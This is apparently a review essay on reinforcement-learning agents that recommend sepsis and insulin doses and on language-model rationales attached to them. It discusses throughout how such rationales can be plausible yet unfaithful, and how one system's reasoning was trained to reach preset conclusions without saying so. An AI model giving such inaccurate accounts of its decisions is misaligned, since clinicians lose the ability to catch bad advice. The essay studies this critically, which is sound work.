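# Language-Model Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Treatment Advice: Do They Earn Clinicians' Trust or Mislead Them?

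## How reinforcement learning recommends treatment, and what an explanation should do

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns which action to take in each situation by maximizing a numerical reward. Researchers have built RL agents that recommend medical treatments, and sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs, has become a standard test case. These agents recommend a dose without explaining why, so some newer systems add a large language model, a program that generates text, to write a short paragraph of reasons, called a rationale.

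In an invented but ordinary case, a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia and sepsis is in intensive care. Her mean arterial pressure is 58 mmHg, and her doctors want at least 65. She has received three litres of intravenous fluid. Her blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen, has gone from 2.9 to 4.1 mmol/L in a few hours. For the next four hours, the agent recommends very little fluid and a moderate dose of norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). Below the dose, the physician reads a rationale: pressure has stayed low despite three litres of fluid, the rising lactate points to poor blood flow, more fluid may end up in the lungs, and early norepinephrine should help.

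An experienced intensive-care doctor might have written the same explanation. It is still unclear whether any of it is related to why the agent chose that dose, or whether reading it makes the physician better at following good doses and overriding bad ones.

### From a patient's record to a dose

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained the founding example of such an agent, the AI Clinician, on hospital records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Its parts are easiest to see in the case of the woman with pneumonia.

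Her state is the description of her that the agent works from. The AI Clinician takes 48 variables for each four-hour window, including age, blood pressure, laboratory values and the fluid she has already received. A clustering method sorted all such windows in the training records into 750 groups of similar patients, and her state is the group whose centre is closest to her numbers. An action is a pair of doses, one of fluids and one of vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues divided each into five levels, the lowest being none, which gives 25 possible actions. The reward comes only at the end, and is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if she dies.

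A policy is the rule that maps each state to a treatment. To find a good one, the agent estimates Q-values. The Q-value of a treatment in a state is the total future reward that the agent expects from giving that treatment there and following its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + γ · V(s′)]

Here s is the present state, a is the treatment, s′ is a possible next state, P is the probability of moving to s′, R is the reward for reaching it, and V is its value. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. The AI Clinician uses 0.99, so a reward of 100 that is eighteen steps (three days) away counts as about 83 now.

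Suppose that, among recorded patients in her state who got moderate norepinephrine and little fluid, 70% moved to a state worth 80 and 30% to a state worth 10. With no reward on the way, the Q-value is 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10), or 58.4. If the split was 60 to 40 for a large volume of fluid and no vasopressor, that Q-value is 51.5. The policy picks the treatment with the higher Q-value, and the physician sees norepinephrine on the screen. The calculation does not explicitly represent fluid in the lungs. If fluid overload harmed patients in the records, the transition probabilities reflect that harm, but the agent has no separate quantity for it that a writer could look up.

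### Learning from old records

An agent that treats sepsis cannot experiment on patients, so it learns offline, from records of what clinicians did and what happened next. Komorowski and colleagues trained theirs on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions from one Boston teaching hospital. They counted how often each treatment in each state led to each next state, and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times to keep the agent close to treatments that clinicians use. Then they ran policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, calculates its values, switches every state to the treatment with the highest Q-value, and repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

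Evaluating the resulting policy is harder. Nobody had treated a patient with it, so the researchers had to estimate its value from patients whom clinicians had treated under their own policy, which is called off-policy evaluation. Their method, weighted importance sampling, weights each recorded patient by how well her actual treatment fits the new policy. At every step, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose by the probability that clinicians would choose it, then multiplies these ratios over the patient's stay.

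A policy that always took its preferred dose would give zero weight to any patient whose doctors departed from it even once. The researchers therefore softened theirs, so that it takes its preferred dose 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% among the other 24. Suppose clinicians give the preferred dose 20% of the time. A patient who received it gets a ratio of 0.99/0.2, or about 5. A patient who received a different dose, one that clinicians choose 30% of the time, gets a ratio of about 0.001, which nearly removes her from the estimate. The result can therefore depend on the small number of patients whose doctors happened to agree with the agent almost every time.

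On 79,073 admissions from 128 other US hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the agent's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians'. The agent recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave, with patients on vasopressors 30% of the time rather than 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses came close to the recommended ones. This does not show that following the recommendations lowered mortality, because doses were not assigned at random, and patients who got far more vasopressor than the agent advised may already have been the sickest. The value estimate is also uncertain. When the researchers held the agent's policy fixed and recalculated the clinicians' policy in 500 ways, the agent's lower confidence bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of runs. The paper calls for prospective trials. The study did not use a language model or have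 clinicians read the advice, so it can show what there is to explain but little about how an explanation would work.

Later agents have kept much of this design. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, again use 48 variables, four-hour steps and 25 actions, but replace the 750 groups with a neural network that reads the variables directly. They focus on the reward, because one based on survival alone scores a patient who walks out of hospital the same as one who leaves with failed kidneys. Since an offline agent cannot test its choices, its behaviour depends heavily on what the reward measures. They had a language model grade discharge summaries from 1 to 5 for how well the patient's course had gone, and learned a reward from those grades. The resulting policy was associated with more days free of organ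 support and faster recovery from shock, at about the same estimated mortality.

### Two things called reinforcement learning

In Tan and colleagues' system, which also contains a language model, RL trains the agent that chooses fluids and vasopressors. Elsewhere, developers use RL to train language models themselves, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. There the state is the text so far, the action is the next fragment of a word, and the reward is the rating. A language model trained this way may discuss norepinephrine fluently, but its training did not reward it for finding the dose that keeps patients alive over three days.

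The difference decides what a piece of text can be evidence of. When a language model gives the treatment advice itself, the reasoning it writes at least comes from the program that gave the advice. When an RL agent picks the dose and a language model then writes the reasons, the text is a post-hoc explanation: one that a method or model produces after the decision without having made it. The language model in the invented case never chose norepinephrine. It received a choice and wrote something to go with it, and how good the text can be depends on what else it received. (In Tan and colleagues' system the language model does write short justifications, but for its grades of discharge summaries. They give no reasons for any dose.)

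### Why people want reasons

Clinicians usually get a score or a recommendation without the reasoning, as Ankolekar observes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (2026), and may then have to explain to a patient something they do not fully understand themselves. Regulators want reasons too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats decision support software as a medical device unless it meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions fails this criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time for such a review, and it lists sepsis alarms among its examples of devices. The agency has not said how urgent a decision must be to count as time-critical,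 according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Still, an agent that sets vasopressor doses in septic shock would almost certainly count as a device, however good its rationale. In the European Union, the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 13*) requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers, such as hospitals, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. For medical devices this duty starts on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. Ankolekar presents this as a right that patients can use against medical AI in general, but it covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex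 III (European Commission, *Article 86*), whereas medical devices come under the high-risk rules through Annex I.

Researchers disagree about whether medical AI needs to be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend towards one. Opponents of a requirement point out that doctors prescribe acetaminophen and many antidepressants without fully knowing how they work, because trials show that they are effective. Supporters answer that a drug's effect carries over from one hospital to the next far better than an algorithm's accuracy. They cite an eye-screening model that outperformed specialists in development but could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit Thai hospital. Blackman and Veerapen mostly side with the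 opponents. They argue that a clinician can judge whether an algorithm suits a patient from a description of its training data, and that a wrong answer can still come with an explanation that seems rational. However, the comparison with drugs assumes that there have been trials. The 2018 AI Clinician had only an off-policy estimate to support it, and a physician without trial results has more reason to want to know how the system works.

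### Faithful or plausible, trusted or followed

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the decision. Plausibility is the degree to which it seems convincing to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. The invented rationale, which cites a rising lactate, is plausible but not faithful. An agent built like the AI Clinician works from a single four-hour window and treats the future as depending only on that window. It has the current lactate of 4.1 but no record of the earlier 2.9, so the rise cannot have affected the recommendation. Most physicians would still find the rationale persuasive, because a rising lactate would influence their own decisions. Few would be convinced by a faithful explanation, which might be that the patient falls in group 412, where recorded patients did somewhat better on this pair of doses than on the others.

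Explanations that predate language models have the same weakness. To show that their agent relied on sensible information, Komorowski and colleagues trained a second model, a random forest, to predict when the policy gives each drug, and ranked the variables by their importance to that prediction. The ranking is a feature attribution, a numerical score for how much each input contributed to a decision. It describes the random forest, and it describes the agent only to the extent that the forest imitates it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not make the advice correct, but it can reveal a bad reason for a bad dose, which is one of the more useful things an explanation could do.

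Trust is a clinician's stated belief that the system or its advice is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the clinician follows the advice or overrides it. Trust and reliance can differ: a doctor may rate a system highly and still give the dose she had in mind, or doubt the system and follow its advice anyway. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following advice that is wrong. The FDA's definition of automation bias also includes failing to act because no prompt came, and the agency warns that the bias grows when action is urgent. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

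### When more reliance helps

A little arithmetic shows why a rise in trust or adherence, taken alone, is neither good nor bad news. Let the advice be right with probability a, and let clinicians on their own be right with probability h. Suppose an explanation raises adherence by d on all cases, good advice and bad alike, so that in a fraction d of them the clinician now takes the agent's dose in place of her own. She gains where the advice is right and she would have been wrong. She loses where the advice is wrong and she would have been right. The change in accuracy is

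a·d·(1 − h) − (1 − a)·d·h

Suppose a clinician alone is right in 60% of 1,000 decisions (h = 0.6), and an explanation tips 10% of decisions towards the advice, whether the advice is right or wrong (d = 0.1). If the advice is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8), the explanation tips 80 decisions towards right advice, 32 of which would otherwise have been wrong. It also tips 20 towards wrong advice, 12 of which would otherwise have been right. The net gain is 20 correct decisions, or +0.02. If a = 0.5, the explanation corrects 20 decisions but makes 30 wrong, a change of −0.01. The net change simplifies to d·(a − h), so increasing adherence equally for right and wrong advice helps exactly when the advice is better than the clinician. Nobody knows a with any confidence for sepsis agents. An off-policy value of 84.5 estimates average reward, not the share of doses that are right.

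An explanation helps more if it raises adherence to right advice more than adherence to wrong advice. With a = 0.5 again, raising adherence by 0.1 only on right advice produces a gain of 20 instead of the loss of 10. If the explanation also lowers adherence to wrong advice by 0.1, the gain is 50. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a study reports only the overall rise in adherence.

The formula assumes that h is the same whether the agent is right or wrong. This is a simplification, since a confusing patient may well lead both the agent and the doctor to err. It does not affect the total when adherence rises equally on right and wrong advice, provided h is the clinicians' average over all cases, but it matters when the increases differ. Suppose a = 0.8 and adherence rises by 0.05 on right advice and 0.1 on wrong advice. With h at 0.6 throughout, the gain is 4 correct decisions per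 1,000. If clinicians alone are right 70% of the time where the agent is right and 20% where it is wrong, which still averages 60%, the gain is 8. The formula also counts every error as equally serious, although some errors in intensive care do more harm than others.

A faithful explanation could help a physician catch a bad recommendation. Suppose the agent's dose depends on a blood pressure reading of 38 that came from a kinked line. A physician who can see the line has grounds to override the dose if the rationale names that reading, but not if it cites lactate instead, however persuasively.

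## What the language model is shown when it writes the rationale

The information a language model receives limits how faithful its rationale can be. For example, it can name the faulty blood pressure reading behind a dose only if it has information showing that the reading mattered. In some published systems, the model receives the patient's data and the chosen treatment, and has to supply the reasons itself. Others also give it numbers and rules from inside the agent. In a few, a language model proposes or chooses the treatment, so its text may be part of how the choice was made. More information does not guarantee a faithful rationale, because the model can ignore or misread it. But a model that receives nothing from inside the agent can report the agent's reasons only when they happen to match the usual medical ones.

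### The patient's data and the chosen treatment

*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) combines an RL agent for sepsis with a language model that explains the agent's advice. The agent uses 30 variables in four-hour windows to choose one of four actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. Its reward penalizes death within 48 hours and gives credit for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, an oxygen saturation above 94% and a lactate below 2 mmol/L. Before the agent estimates values, the patient's state passes through an attention layer, which learns how heavily to weigh each variable.

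Little of this seems to reach the language model. The system places the patient on a map of similar patients, then uses that position and the chosen action to search a database of sepsis knowledge that experts selected. It pastes the closest passages into a prompt, and LLaMA 3.2-Vision, a model that can run on a hospital's own computers, writes the rationale. The paper's introduction and overview diagram suggest that the patient's current vital signs go in as well. Kumar and colleagues do not describe passing on Q-values or attention weights, and without them the model has no information about how close the decision was or which variables counted most. The search also favours agreement with the chosen action, because that action is part of the query. A choice of fluids, for example, will tend to bring back passages about fluids.

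The recommended treatment may not be the agent's choice, because two other models can override it. The researchers trained XGBoost (a set of decision trees) and TabNet (a neural network for tabular data) to predict the treatment from the same variables. For fluids and for vasopressors, the system takes the higher of the two models' probabilities. It then recommends whichever treatment has the higher figure, provided that figure exceeds a threshold, ω. Otherwise, it recommends the agent's choice.

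In the example of the woman with pneumonia, suppose the agent chooses vasopressors and the threshold is an invented 0.6. XGBoost gives fluids a probability of 0.72 and vasopressors 0.15, while TabNet gives them 0.50 and 0.35. The higher figure for each treatment is 0.72 for fluids and 0.35 for vasopressors, so the system recommends fluids. The language model receives that recommendation along with passages on fluid resuscitation, and writes that her low blood pressure and high lactate call for more volume. A physician could mistake this for the agent's reasoning, but it defends a treatment the agent did not choose. If XGBoost's figure for fluids had been 0.58, the system would have kept the agent's choice, and the language model would probably have cited the same blood pressure and lactate as reasons for a vasopressor.

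Such overrides are probably common for fluids. The agent alone picked fluids in 15% of the test cases where fluids were the correct answer, and the combined system picked them in 60%. If both figures come from the same cases, the agent alone would have missed at least three quarters of the system's correct fluid recommendations.

Kumar and colleagues print two of the rationales and call the model's output clinically sound. One gives persistent low blood pressure and a raised lactate as the reasons for a vasopressor. The other gives stable vital signs and a normal lactate as the reasons for not treating. Most intensive-care doctors would find both reasonable, but the paper's ranking of the variables that predict treatment looks rather different. To check their data preparation, the researchers trained an XGBoost model to predict the four actions and scored each variable by its gain, the average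 improvement in the model's fit when it splits patients on that variable. Oxygen saturation came first with 911, followed by platelets (732), mean arterial pressure (240), hours since admission to intensive care (180), a coma score (138) and ethnicity (117). Lactate, which both rationales cite, is not among the eight clinical and demographic variables listed.

The rationales may still be right. The ranking averages over all patients, so lactate may still decide a particular case. The ranking also describes XGBoost, not the agent, whose attention plot for one patient puts the most weight on mean arterial pressure. Lactate is also part of the agent's reward. But the ranking shows what kind of reason this design would miss. If ethnicity changed a recommendation, a physician would want to know, but a language model working from general sepsis knowledge and the name of a treatment would have no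 basis for mentioning it.

The reported sampling settings are also odd. A language model writes by drawing each next fragment of a word at random, and a higher setting for "temperature" makes the draw favour the most likely fragments less. Typical values lie between 0 and about 1. Kumar and colleagues report a temperature of 4.7, with the draw limited to the 100 most likely fragments. A fragment that is 20 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is only about 1.9 times as likely at 4.7. Text drawn at 4.7 would probably be incoherent, but the printed samples are coherent, so the figure may be a misprint. If it is accurate, the model could give different reasons each time for the same treatment in the same patient.

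The paper concludes that plain-language explanations help build clinicians' trust, but it reports no test with clinicians to support this.

### The agent's values and rules

*Delphi* (Tao, Qin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives the language model much more information. Its sepsis system combines a neural network that estimates Q-values with a set of if–then rules. Some of the rules are based on guidelines that physicians supplied. The researchers extracted others from the behaviour of a pretrained network, discarding patterns that appeared too rarely and building the rules around the variables to which the network's Q-values were most sensitive.

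One rule in the paper recommends a medium vasopressor dose if mean arterial pressure is low and lactate is high. Since "low" and "high" are matters of degree, the system scores each condition between 0 and 1 with a smooth curve. A pressure of 55 mmHg, on a curve centred at 65, scores 0.9. A lactate of 3.8 mmol/L, on a curve centred at 2.5, scores 0.7. The system multiplies the scores and then multiplies the result by the rule's confidence weight, which it learns in training and which is 0.8 here:

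0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504

The result is the rule's support for that dose in that patient. The paper's figures are loosely rounded, and its two curves give 0.88 and 0.66, with a support of 0.46. For the woman with pneumonia, whose pressure is 58 and lactate 4.1, the same rule would give about 0.44.

A gating mechanism then weighs the rules against the network's Q-values and picks the action. Finally, the large language model DeepSeek-V3 receives the patient's measurements, the Q-values, the activated rules with their confidence, and the guideline rules that support the recommendation. It also receives a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The researchers learned a graph from hospital records for each of six kinds of organ failure, and the system adjusts the strength of the graph's links for each patient.

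With these inputs, the model could write things that the model in Kumar and colleagues' system could not. If the Q-values are 58.4 for norepinephrine and 51.5 for a large volume of fluid, it can report a clear preference, and if they are 58.4 and 58.1, it can warn that the two are nearly tied. It can also name the rule that fired and state how well the patient fits it, so a physician can object if the pressure reading is false. When Tao and colleagues removed the rules, the policy's estimated value by weighted importance sampling fell from 1.47 to 0.91. A rationale that cites a rule therefore refers to something that shaped the policy as a whole, although the rule may have had little influence on the dose in question.

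The language model is still not shown everything behind the decision. A Q-value does not explain why the network prefers a dose. If the network prefers a low dose and the rule a medium one, the outcome depends on the gate, but the listed inputs do not include the weight that the gate gave to each side. The model could then credit the rule for a dose that the network chose. The guideline material includes only rules that support the recommendation, although a physician deciding whether to override it might learn more from the rules against it. The causal graphs can also be wrong, because the method behind them infers the direction of influence from statistical patterns in past records and can err when an unrecorded factor affects two variables. An arrow from low blood volume to low blood pressure is good physiology, but other arrows may be artefacts of which patients got which test.

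Tao and colleagues call each decision traceable. They evaluated the policy on past records and asked eight intensive-care physicians to rate the recommendations, but they report no test of whether each explanation agrees with the Q-values and rules behind it. A simple test would be to swap the Q-values of two treatments in the prompt, keep the patient's data the same, and see whether the explanation changes. Without such a test, we know only that DeepSeek-V3 had the information it needed for a faithful explanation.

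### A language model that imitates the agent

A language model can also take over the agent's job, so that the model explaining the treatment is the one that chose it. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) does this for insulin pumps. An RL agent first learned to dose insulin for simulated patients. A program then turned each row of glucose readings in the agent's records into a labelled description, with entries such as the current level, the insulin still active in the body and a trend like "rising rapidly". Two open language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, learned from these descriptions to produce the dose the agent had given. In use, the language model receives a description and writes both a dose and an explanation.

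Unlike in the two sepsis systems above, the same program picks the dose and explains it. But its training examples paired states with doses, and nothing in the training described why the agent had picked those doses. The paper attributes the explanations to the language ability that the models already had. The method is more accurately described as teaching a language model to dose like an RL expert than to "think like an RL expert", the description in earlier workshop slides on the same controller, Sarkar's *Explainable Insulin Pump Control with LLMs for Type 1 Diabetes* (2025). The original agent simulates roughly the next half hour before it chooses a dose. If it holds back insulin because that simulation ends in dangerously low glucose, the language model can learn to hold back insulin in the same situations without running a simulation, and then explain the dose with whatever diabetes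 advice fits.

It is also unclear how closely the copy follows the original agent. Sarkar lists action error, the difference between the two programs' choices, among the paper's analyses but gives no figure for it. In simulated adults, the LLaMA version kept glucose in the target range 73.5% of the time, against 69.1% for the agent, and its rate of extreme glucose values was 1.6%, against 2.8%. The paper suggests that writing doses as text smooths out the agent's sudden swings. A separate safety layer may also explain some of the improvement. Whatever the cause, the two programs behave differently, so the copy's rationale can't be assumed to explain the agent's choices.

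The safety layer creates a further mismatch between the text and the dose because it acts after the language model has written both. It cuts the dose if it would push active insulin above the patient's limit, and cancels any extra dose if glucose is already near the low end and falling fast. A patient might then read that the pump is giving a correction of 1.5 units while it delivers 0.9. The paper describes no step that rewrites the text after these changes. It describes a detector that discards the output if the text and dose seriously contradict each other, such as when a large dose comes with a statement that glucose is falling rapidly. The detector can't catch a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the dose.

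One of the paper's examples shows that a plausible rationale can pass evaluation even when it seems to misstate the trend. The rationale for giving no insulin is that glucose, at 165 mg/dL, is falling fast, and the evaluation printed beneath it calls the explanation outstanding. The earlier readings are 150, 130 and 200. The paper does not state their order, but in another example, where glucose is 195 and "rising", the earlier readings are 180, 165 and 150, which makes sense only with the newest first. Read the same way, glucose in the praised example had been climbing from 130 to 165. The language model seems to have repeated the trend label it received, and the evaluator seems to have accepted it.

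According to the paper, human evaluators judged more than 90% of explanations in 100 scenarios to be consistent with the sensor data and with good diabetes practice. It does not identify the evaluators or describe how they judged. The workshop slides quote one unnamed clinician. Many of the explanations also address patients, who can't check the same things as intensive-care physicians. For a future device, Sarkar proposes having a smaller model set the dose while the explanations are generated separately on a phone. That would make sense for speed, but if a different model wrote the explanations, they would be post-hoc again.

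### A language model that proposes and a critic that chooses

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, instead used a language model to propose treatments and a critic to score them. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the treatments clinicians gave patients with sepsis. It reads the chart as labelled text and assigns a probability to each of the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The system draws eight candidates according to these probabilities. The critic, a group of neural networks trained on recorded outcomes, then estimates each candidate's Q-value. The system sets aside candidates on which the critic's two internal estimates disagree too much, unless that would leave none, and recommends the remaining candidate with the highest Q-value.

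The critic can have much more influence on the result than this description suggests. Suppose that the language model gives norepinephrine with little fluid a probability of 0.3, that the critic ranks it above every other action, and that its two estimates agree closely enough. The system recommends it whenever it appears at least once among the eight draws, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁸ ≈ 0.94

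Imitating clinicians would lead to this treatment 30% of the time, and the critic's ranking raises that to 94%. The ranking is therefore the main reason a patient gets it.

A separately trained language model writes the rationale without receiving that ranking. Once the system has fixed the action, this model gets the action and up to four recent sets of observations, but not the critic's values, the rejected candidates or the degree of disagreement. Its inputs are close to those used for the rationale in Kumar and colleagues' system, even though a language model now also helps choose the dose. Pei and colleagues state that they do not treat the text as an account of the computation that produced the action. They separated the rationale from the choice of action so that a fluent argument could not change the treatment. This is a sensible precaution, but it also means that the text cannot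 include the main reason the action was chosen.

The language model that writes the rationales was trained on 2,464 explanations of treatments that clinicians had actually given, but in use it explains treatments that the critic selected. Another language model wrote the original explanations with access to each patient's whole stay, including the outcome. The researchers removed the outcomes and checked the statements against earlier observations, but they acknowledge that some hindsight may remain.

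The text can describe the chart. In 1,000 test decisions, Pei and colleagues counted how often the rationale raised a theme and supported it with an abnormal value. Shock came up more often as lactate rose, and kidney trouble more often as creatinine rose. This suggests that the text responds to the patient's data, which is of some use at the bedside. In the paper's illustration, the system recommends continuing a high volume of fluid although blood pressure is stable, lactate is normal and the patient has already received a lot of fluid. A reviewer who sees the observations, recommendation and text on one screen notices the conflict and lowers the dose. The reviewer is hypothetical, however, and the study did not evaluate how clinicians use the interface.

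The language model may not add much to the choice either. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary neural network that imitates clinicians from the numbers alone, the estimated value before selection was the same (0.583 on a scale from −1 to 1), and selection by the critic raised it in both cases. They conclude that the gain comes from the selection, not the use of language. The gain is uncertain because the importance weights were so concentrated on a few of the 500 patients that the estimate had about as much information behind it as two patients would provide.

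### A language model that simulates before it prescribes

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) go further by letting the language model make the final decision in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*. Their system, SepsisAgent, also uses Qwen3-4B and the 25 dose combinations. The model writes an assessment of the patient and proposes up to three treatments at a time. A simulator trained on hospital records predicts the patient's vital signs and laboratory values four hours later under each treatment. The model receives these predictions, can request more, and then prescribes.

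Here the language model is the RL agent. In the last stage of training, it treats simulated patients. It receives a large reward if a patient survives, an equal penalty if the patient dies, smaller rewards or penalties for changes in lactate and organ function, and a penalty for breaking sepsis guidelines. Its text is a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before or with its own answer. The model writes this text before the prescription and takes it as input when choosing, so the reasoning can influence the dose, which a post-hoc explanation cannot do. But it may not, because a model may settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that leads to it.

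The earlier training stages give some reason to suspect this. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write examples of good clinical reasoning, about 100,000 for the first stage. The prompt included the treatment that the physician had chosen, with instructions to make the reasoning lead to that treatment and not to mention having seen it. SepsisAgent thus learned its style of reasoning from arguments whose conclusions were fixed in advance. The later reward covers outcomes and guidelines, and does not depend on whether the stated reasons match the choice.

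In the published sample of its reasoning, the patient is a 76-year-old man with a mean arterial pressure of about 70 mmHg and a lactate of 2.6 mmol/L. The model simulates low, medium and very high fluid without vasopressors, and chooses very high because the simulator predicts the best lactate (1.3) and pressure (83), with good urine output. A physician can check these specific claims against the simulator's output. But the text leaves out that the same output predicts an oxygen saturation of 90% with very high fluid and 99.5% with low fluid, a difference that matters when the danger is fluid in the lungs.

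At hour 48 the model is still giving very high fluid, partly on the grounds that early sepsis requires it. Its rationale lists a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL and no evidence of acute kidney injury. But creatinine was 0.9 at hour 4, and a rise of 0.3 within 48 hours meets the usual definition of acute kidney injury, so the rationale is wrong. A physician who saw only the latest value and the fluent paragraph around it could easily miss the error. The later course in the example includes a negative liver enzyme level, so it appears to be simulated, and no real patient was at risk.

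Access to a simulator alone does not reliably improve a model's choices. Wu and colleagues gave one to general-purpose language models without further training. By one off-policy estimate, the value of GPT-4.1-mini's policy rose from 6.13 to 7.61, but that of Gemini-3-Flash's fell from 8.17 to 4.05. Such models tended to favor short-term gains, such as a quick recovery in blood pressure, and to fail to account for the risks of too much fluid or vasopressor. The same caution applies to Delphi, where DeepSeek-V3 must interpret Q-values and rules that it was not specifically trained to read. After its full training, SepsisAgent scored 10.01 on the same estimate, compared with 5.06 for clinicians. It also followed the guideline rules in 98% of its decisions, but none of these figures measures whether its reasoning is faithful.

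None of the five systems is ready for clinical use. Their developers evaluated them on past records or in simulation. Wu and colleagues state that SepsisAgent is not intended for direct clinical deployment, Pei and colleagues call for prospective evaluation before any clinical use, and Sarkar describes the insulin results as pre-clinical. A physician reading a rationale from such a system may benefit most from knowing which program chose the treatment and what it passed to the language model that wrote the rationale, but none of the sample rationales in these papers includes that information.

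## Tests of whether the text matches the agent's policy

None of the sepsis and insulin papers above tested whether a rationale correctly explained why the agent recommended a treatment. Researchers have run such tests mainly on games and simulated machines, where they can query the agent as often as they like. Like the sepsis systems, these tests pair a language model with a separate RL agent, but the tasks are much simpler than intensive care.

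### A moon lander and a balancing pole

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models on two standard tasks. In Cartpole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the state consists of four numbers, such as the angle of the pole. In Lunar Lander, an agent lands a craft on a pad by firing a left, right or main engine or doing nothing, and the state consists of eight numbers. The researchers trained an agent for each task, picked 15 representative states per task, and had each language model explain the agent's action in each state. They averaged the scores over three runs.

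The prompt gave the models a lot of help. It described the task, the effect of the engines and some common mistakes, then gave the state, the chosen action and a feature attribution for each input. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, which moves the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how strongly the agent's output responds to each one along the way.

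Human graders scored each text from 0 to 2 on two scales. Soundness is whether the text describes the effects of the action correctly and connects them to the agent's goal. Fidelity is whether it names the inputs with the highest attributions. If tilt and rotation speed counted most, a text that cites both scores 2 for fidelity, one that cites only tilt scores 1, and one that cites vertical speed instead scores 0. The Lunar Lander results were as follows, with soundness first and fidelity second:

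| Language model | Step-by-step prompting | With search | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 / 1.93 | 2.00 / 2.00 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 / 1.51 | 1.90 / 1.87 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 / 1.36 | 1.57 / 1.51 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 / 1.02 | 1.84 / 1.69 | 1.75 / 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 / 0.72 | 1.22 / 1.18 | 1.81 / 1.72 |
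| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.90 / 1.81 |

The search is adapted from Monte Carlo tree search. The language model drafts an explanation, criticizes it, rewrites it and grades the result. It then picks a promising draft and repeats the cycle, four times in all, and the draft with the best grade becomes the explanation. This helped GPT-4o a great deal and Llama 3.1 8B much less, probably because a model that writes weak explanations is also weak at criticizing them. When DeepSeek R1 took over the criticism and grading, Llama 3.1 8B's explanations reached 2.00 for soundness and 1.83 for fidelity.

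For the fine-tuning, o1-preview wrote 500 explanations per task and the researchers checked them by hand. Training on these examples raised the smallest model's score slightly above that of GPT-4o with search. When the researchers ran the search on the fine-tuned Llama models, the models' scores fell.

### What a high score means

A language model could score 2 for fidelity by finding the largest attributions in its prompt and working them into a sensible sentence. A system like Delphi needs this skill because it gives its language model Q-values and rules. But the test does not show that a model can work out an agent's reasons without being given them, which Kumar and colleagues' design seems to require. The test also assumes the attributions are correct, although Integrated Gradients can produce different attributions with different baselines.

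A second problem is that any text that scores 0 for soundness automatically scores 0 for fidelity. For example, a text might say that the agent fired the left engine to counter a right tilt, when that engine counters a left tilt. The text gets no credit for naming tilt, though tilt may well have been the most important input. This rule helps explain why the two scores in each cell of the table are so close. Of the 198 graded Lunar Lander explanations that Belouadah and colleagues break down, 38 scored 0 for soundness and 38 scored 0 for fidelity. Under the rule these must be the same 38, so every text that scored above 0 for soundness also scored above 0 for fidelity. The main worry about medical rationales is that they will be sensible but give the wrong reasons. This sample contains no clear case of that, presumably because the models were given the right reasons.

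The rule also penalizes accurate reports of a bad agent. If an agent acts for a reason that conflicts with its goal, a text that reports this reason can be judged unsound and therefore score 0 on both scales, even though in medicine it would be the text most worth reading.

The tasks are also far simpler than intensive care. The Lunar Lander prompt lists what an engine does to tilt and speed, but nobody could write such a list for norepinephrine, because its effect depends on the patient. Sepsis agents often choose among 25 actions using nearly 50 inputs. Even moving from Cartpole to Lunar Lander raised GPT-4o's share of unsound explanations by 33 percentage points and Llama 3.1 70B's by 48. The shares for o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 did not change, so better models may cope with more complex tasks. However, results from two games can't show how complex a task they can handle.

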